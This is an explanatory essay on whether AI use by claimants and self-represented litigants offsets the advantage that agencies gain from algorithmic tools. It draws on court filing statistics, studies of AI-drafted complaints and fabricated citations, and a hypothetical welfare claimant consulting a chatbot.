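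Parents, teachers and activists then formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm, held a summit and began drafting a policy brief. The mayor paused the project, and Barry decided to recommend dropping its data component, according to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling*. One organiser also helped chair an official group on youth detention, which gave access to the leaders of every local elected body, as the Bush Foundation's *Oyate Hotanin* recounts. In January 2019 the three governments dissolved the agreement.

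It helped the opponents that no model was yet in use and no agency depended on one. They also dealt directly with elected leaders who had to defend the plan in public. In Allegheny and Amsterdam, by contrast, the agency that wanted the tool ran the consultation and could decide what to do with the answers. People there wanted to stop the tool but could at best improve it.

Most groups cannot count on a coalition like St. Paul's forming in time. A law like Oakland's makes such public decisions routine, and participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops wanted something similar for child protection. Such a law would not guarantee them the result they want, since Detroit's council heard the objections and voted for the contract anyway. A commission for child protection would also need seats for adults who grew up in care, because parents cannot be relied on to speak for children whose interests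 differ from their own.

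## Does it help when the people affected use AI too?

Few people can stop an agency from adopting a tool, but anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to explain an official letter or draft an appeal. If claimants and defendants use AI too, the official's advantage might shrink without any change in the law. US court records allow a partial test because they show who files without a lawyer and how those cases end.

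### More people sue without a lawyer

For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended roughly 11 percent of civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year (*Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026). The number of cases in which someone had no lawyer rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers hardly changed. Nearly all the growth came from people who sued, and the number defending a case alone fell slightly.

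Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those filed in early 2026. AI drafting may be more common in state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Among complaints filed there by people without lawyers, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

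These figures depend heavily on method. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate against filings that cited invented cases, where AI had almost certainly written some of the text.

AI may not be the main cause of the rise in lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and to the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which leaves people to sue for themselves. But the retreat it describes began in 2025, and the share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024. Debt is also a weak explanation, because people who fall behind on debts are mostly defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs.

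*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners are a useful comparison because they have much less access to chatbots, but most already filed without a lawyer, so their rate of self-representation had little room to rise. All three researchers work for an AI company, micro1.

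### Few of them win

From 1998 to 2017, before chatbots were widely used, people who sued without a lawyer in federal court lost 96 percent of the time, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within six months of filing, before and after chatbots became common. Dismissals by judges rose from 60 to 63 percent of these cases and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Wins stayed under 1 percent. Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses as a possible improvement, though about half of it became dismissals, which are not much better for the person suing. The rise in the number of settlements, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, is more encouraging. Many more people probably got something, though each had about the same chance as before.

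Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored civil rights and similar complaints for signs of AI writing, based on how even their sentences were, how varied their vocabulary was, and how often they used words typical of AI. High-scoring complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and more of them ended before the other side had answered. Among the few cases that reached a clear judgment, the person suing won 6.4 percent of the high-scoring ones and 8.4 percent of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

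This doesn't mean that a chatbot harms a case, because the people who turn to AI may be those whose claims no lawyer would take, and some of them would otherwise have given up. The score is also a rough proxy, since some complaints written before ChatGPT pass its threshold. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may help more people draft complaints without helping more of them get a remedy.

Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has received better complaints from people without lawyers and better-informed replies to motions to dismiss. But one reply seemed to make sense until she found that it cited cases that did not exist.

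Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, count more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. Such filings are increasing both from lawyers and from people without them. The total is small beside the 41,490 federal cases in a single year, but it includes only the inventions that somebody noticed. A person who files an invented citation can be sanctioned, and the judge may well doubt everything else in the document. Liu and colleagues ask whether courts could check citations automatically. If a court did this at filing and told the person what it found, they could correct the mistake before a judge saw it.

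### One claimant and one flag

Suppose a city uses a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. A woman who has moved four times in two years to get away from a violent partner applies, and the model flags her largely because she has had so many addresses. The city withholds her payments and sends a letter that asks for bank statements but doesn't mention the model. She asks a chatbot for help.

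| Her task | What the assistant can do | What it needs from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the letter | Explain it in her language and find the deadline | Nothing |
| Send the documents | Check her bank statements against the income she declared | Nothing |
| Complain about the delay | Find the legal time limit and draft the complaint | Nothing |
| Learn why the city chose her | Draft a request for her data and any score | Confirmation that a model scored her |
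| Show that the flag was a mistake | Suggest innocent explanations | The facts that raised her score |
| Show that the model is biased | Explain which tests to run | Results for other applicants |
| Get her payments restarted | Draft the appeal | An official's decision |

The assistant can help with anything that depends on the letter, the law and her own papers, but it can't tell her why the city chose her. She has no reason to ask the city about a model she has never heard of. A good assistant might suggest asking anyway, and European data protection law sometimes entitles her to an answer. Without an answer, she will probably send flawless bank statements and never mention why she moved. A more capable assistant would not solve this, because the missing facts are in the city's files.

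Robodebt is a partial exception, because its rule was simple and the recipients knew their own earnings. A recipient could have given a current AI model the debt notice, payslips and benefit records, and asked what calculation would produce that debt. The method, dividing the year's income by 26, is easy to guess. If the recipient had posted the answer online and thousands of people had copied the argument, the department would have found it much harder to keep its tribunal defeats quiet. Nobody could reconstruct a child protection score this way, since its weights come from the records of hundreds of thousands of other children.

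Something like this copying has happened in Vermont. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, cases filed there without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the federal court to make the immigration service decide their long-delayed applications for green cards or citizenship. Online guides recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in Vermont because its court is considered fast.

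These petitions suit AI well because applicants already know the main facts, which are when they applied and that the agency hasn't decided. They are also requesting very little, since the court can order the agency to decide, but the agency can still reject their applications.

The pattern is different when someone asks a court to review an official's decision. Shah and Levy conclude that benefits appeals are among the categories where self-representation grew most. But their own analysis puts disability benefit reviews among the complex cases, where the self-represented share hardly changed, and Cohen-Sasson found that it fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases. In a review, the person has to find a legal error in a record that the agency compiled, which is harder than telling their own story.

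### Warnings, bans and more software

Officials complain of being swamped by AI-assisted submissions. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that British public bodies are struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims to Britain's employment tribunals rose by 39 percent in a year and the backlog by 55 percent, to 64,000. Judges there warn that AI is making submissions longer and more complex. These claims are against employers, and AI may explain only part of the rise. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases from people representing themselves in its latest financial year, up from 477, but the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

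A backlog hurts the weaker side more, whatever its cause. An agency that has stopped someone's payments can wait for a hearing, but the person usually can't.

Some courts have responded with rules. According to FindLaw, a federal court in Georgia warns people without lawyers that it can punish inaccurate filings, and one federal judge in Ohio forbids AI altogether. A ban applies to both sides, but it burdens a party without a lawyer much more.

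Judges in California are also testing an AI clerk called Learned Hand, and people in court will not know whether a judge has used it on their case, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Two senior judges in Los Angeles told colleagues that it could later help with petitions from people in state prison under the state's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Shah and Levy raise the more drastic possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

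Faster answers would help people waiting in a queue. But if AI summarises or sorts what they wrote, they may lose the human reader most likely to notice something unusual. Colorado's caseworkers were useful because they read the new report and the tool did not.

### Does cheap AI favour the weaker side?

There is a serious argument that it helps when the people affected use AI too. An agency already has lawyers, templates and people who know the rules, so a chatbot adds little to its drafting but a great deal for someone who has none of these. Shah and Levy make this point with a simple economic model. They also warn that AI cuts the cost of suing a federal agency but not the agency's cost of responding. The weaker side can now respond quickly too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* quotes an opponent in several such cases as saying that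 replies to their filings were arriving "within an hour".

But the other side has sped up too. From the years before ChatGPT to mid-2025, the paperwork in a typical case rose by 38 percent where someone had no lawyer, and by 23 percent where everyone had one. Georgetown Law adds that debt collectors use AI to file lawsuits in bulk, hoping that the people they sue will not respond. Drafting is also easier than the rest of legal work. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of multi-step legal work. That score will probably rise quickly, and people without lawyers should benefit when it does.

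Even so, more and better paperwork gives people leverage only over officials who have to respond to it. A court must deal with a complaint, and an agency must deal with an appeal. But Allegheny's call screeners decide whether to investigate a family before the parents know anyone has reported them, so an AI assistant can't help the parents at that point.

### Who goes without

The new users are not mainly the poorest. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented people with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent as the number of self-represented people surged. Complaints that looked AI-written were no more likely than others to come with a waiver. They were more likely to come from someone new to the data, so the growth doesn't come only from a few habitual litigants.

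People who respond to a case seem to have gained less from AI than people who start one. Three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in the United States each year involve someone without a lawyer, and many defendants never appear and lose by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). A chatbot could explain a summons, but only to a defendant who opens the summons and thinks to ask.

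Detained people are the least likely to have help from AI. A defendant in a five-minute bail hearing has no chance to consult anything, and people in prison or immigration detention seldom have open internet access. Cohen-Sasson's figures and Shah and Levy's both exclude prisoners' petitions, and Shah and Levy's also exclude the petitions detained immigrants use to ask a federal judge for release. Since ICE stopped giving many detained immigrants bond hearings, these petitions have been one of their few ways to get released. A relative could draft one with AI on a phone, but would need to know that such petitions exist and have the detainee's papers.
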